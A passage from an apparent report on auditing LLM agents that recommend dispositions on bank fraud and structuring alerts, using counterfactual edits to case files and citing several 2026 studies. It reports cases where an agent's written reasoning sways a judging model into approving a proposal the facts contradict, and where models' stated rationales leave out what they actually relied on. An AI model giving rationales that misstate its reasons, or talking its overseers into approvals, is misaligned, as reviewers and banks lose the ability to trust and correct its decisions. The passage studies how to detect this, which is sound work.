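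A separate validator sensibly stops the language model from approving its own counterfactuals. But the flip rate then measures how often the program finds an edit that changes the validator's result, not what drove the language model's recommendation. If the validator were the import firm's scoring model, deleting the note could not change its output, because the note is not one of its features, and the program would reject the edit that mattered most. To find what caused the agent's disposition, a bank has to count the agent's own dispositions.

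Another weakness is that the final output shows only accepted edits. If an edit does not change the language model's rationale, that is evidence against the rationale, but the analyst would not see it unless the bank also showed the rejected edits.

The results are hard to assess because the paper omits so much detail. Torres and colleagues tested a large and a smaller language model but name neither, and they combine the results for all models and datasets into one row per method. They report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and they refer readers to a section on the counterfactual protocol, but the paper has no such section. They also don't explain how checks that come after the recommendation raised PR-AUC from 0.71 to 0.75. The gap between citation validity and faithfulness is plausible, but a bank should not expect the same figures from its own agent.

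### Other tests on financial agents

Khatchadourian ran a smaller test that is closer to the worked example. A banking agent proposed giving a customer access to a referral offer, and two models, the agent's own and a different one, judged whether the evidence allowed it. The experiment varied the date and whether the judging models saw the agent's written reasoning, with ten repeats of each version.

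When the offer had expired, the different model approved 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's reasoning and 1 of 20 that didn't. The agent's own model rejected all 40. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, and both versions came from one selected task, so the size of the effect may not be the same in other tasks. The result still suggests that an agent's rationale can influence whoever approves its proposal, even when the facts count against the proposal.

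The agent's own model also shows why a tester should list failed runs. It gave no usable decision in 22 of its 120 requests, and 17 of those had no date. Leaving out the failed runs would have removed many of the difficult cases.

In *ReguSim* (2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, to find market manipulation in synthetic trading records. Replacing names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones lowered the models' F1 by 8 to 18 points, although the trades were the same. A rationale that cited only the trades would have left out part of what the models relied on. In a related test, Claude Fable accepted more invalid orders when it also read the trader's explanation. An instruction to explicitly check the order reduced these errors.

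Most evaluations of investigation agents do not test whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones behind its decision. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a test of a credit-card fraud agent on 500 investigations. The test focused on how much evidence the agent recovered, whether its logic was consistent and how many tokens it used. An agent could do well on all three and still misstate the reason for its decision.

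### Edits that create an unrealistic file

The tester can easily remove the source-of-funds note from the import firm's file, but removing the deposit pattern is harder because deleting the deposits would leave the wire unfunded. Replacing the deposits with six of $14,250 would keep the total at $85,500, but each would require a currency transaction report, so the tester would have to add six reports to the file.

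The alert also describes the near-threshold deposits, so the agent can still read about them if the tester leaves the original score and SHAP chart in the file. If the tester recalculates the score, it will probably fall far below the 60 percent cut-off, since it is only 3.6 percent with the deposits unknown. The agent would then review an alert that the bank would not have raised. A bank could try both versions and trust the result more if they agree.

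People can also check the edits before the test. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three people reviewed each of 100 edited pieces of evidence. They found 92 percent plausible and 88 percent consistent with the intended label.

### Reasons that can replace each other

If the file also contained another sufficient reason to escalate, such as a teller's note that the owner had asked which amounts trigger paperwork, removing one item at a time would miss the effect of the source-of-funds note. The same problem arises with the invoice and the note about cash-paying traders.

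Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied the same problem in fixed rules for software access and public benefits. In one example, a family is denied public housing because its assets are too high and because it owns a suitable home. A language model correctly identified the assets as a reason, but the family would still not qualify after reducing them. A change reverses a decision only if it removes every independent reason for it. In six of seven sets of rules, when a denial had several reasons, correcting only one of them almost never reversed it. The exception was a set whose reasons all shared one feature.

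An agent is less predictable than fixed rules, but the remedy is the same. The tester also has to remove items together, starting with those that support the same conclusion. Removing both notes would show that the agent had relied on them.

### Cost and later model versions

Reviewing each of the import firm's three versions 20 times takes 60 reviews, or 300 model calls if each review takes five. Removing each of 21 items separately would take 440 reviews, including 20 of the original file. Removing every possible pair would add 4,200. The basic test is fairly cheap, at least with a small model. Khatchadourian spent about $27 on roughly 1,050 simulated banking conversations, most of them with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. At that rate, 60 would cost less than $2.

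A small test may also predict how an agent handles larger files. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) used five documents to predict how agents would decide after reading 45 others. The test predicted the direction and size of the effect, but it missed some agents' susceptibility.

Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. *LLM Output Drift* notes that a financial institution may have to reproduce a decision months or years later, when the provider may no longer offer the same model. The bank could avoid this by testing a random sample of alerts within days after they are decided and keeping the results with the case files. It should also record the settings that its software actually sends. In some of Khatchadourian's older experiments, the logs listed a temperature of zero although the requests had not specified one.

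### The analyst who approves the disposition

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example of an agent that reviews alerts about structuring and fast-moving funds. The agent can only recommend a disposition, which an analyst has to approve. Rerunning such an agent with a changed case file explains the recommendation but not the approval. The bank cannot test the analyst the same way, because the analyst will remember the original file.

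The bank could instead give each version of the file to different analysts, chosen at random. This would show how its analysts usually respond to the note, but not why one of them approved this escalation. Twenty reviews of each version would require 60 analysts, which few banks could spare for one alert. A smaller team could review different versions of many alerts of the same type, with no analyst seeing the same alert twice. The results would then apply to that type of alert, not specifically to the import firm's.
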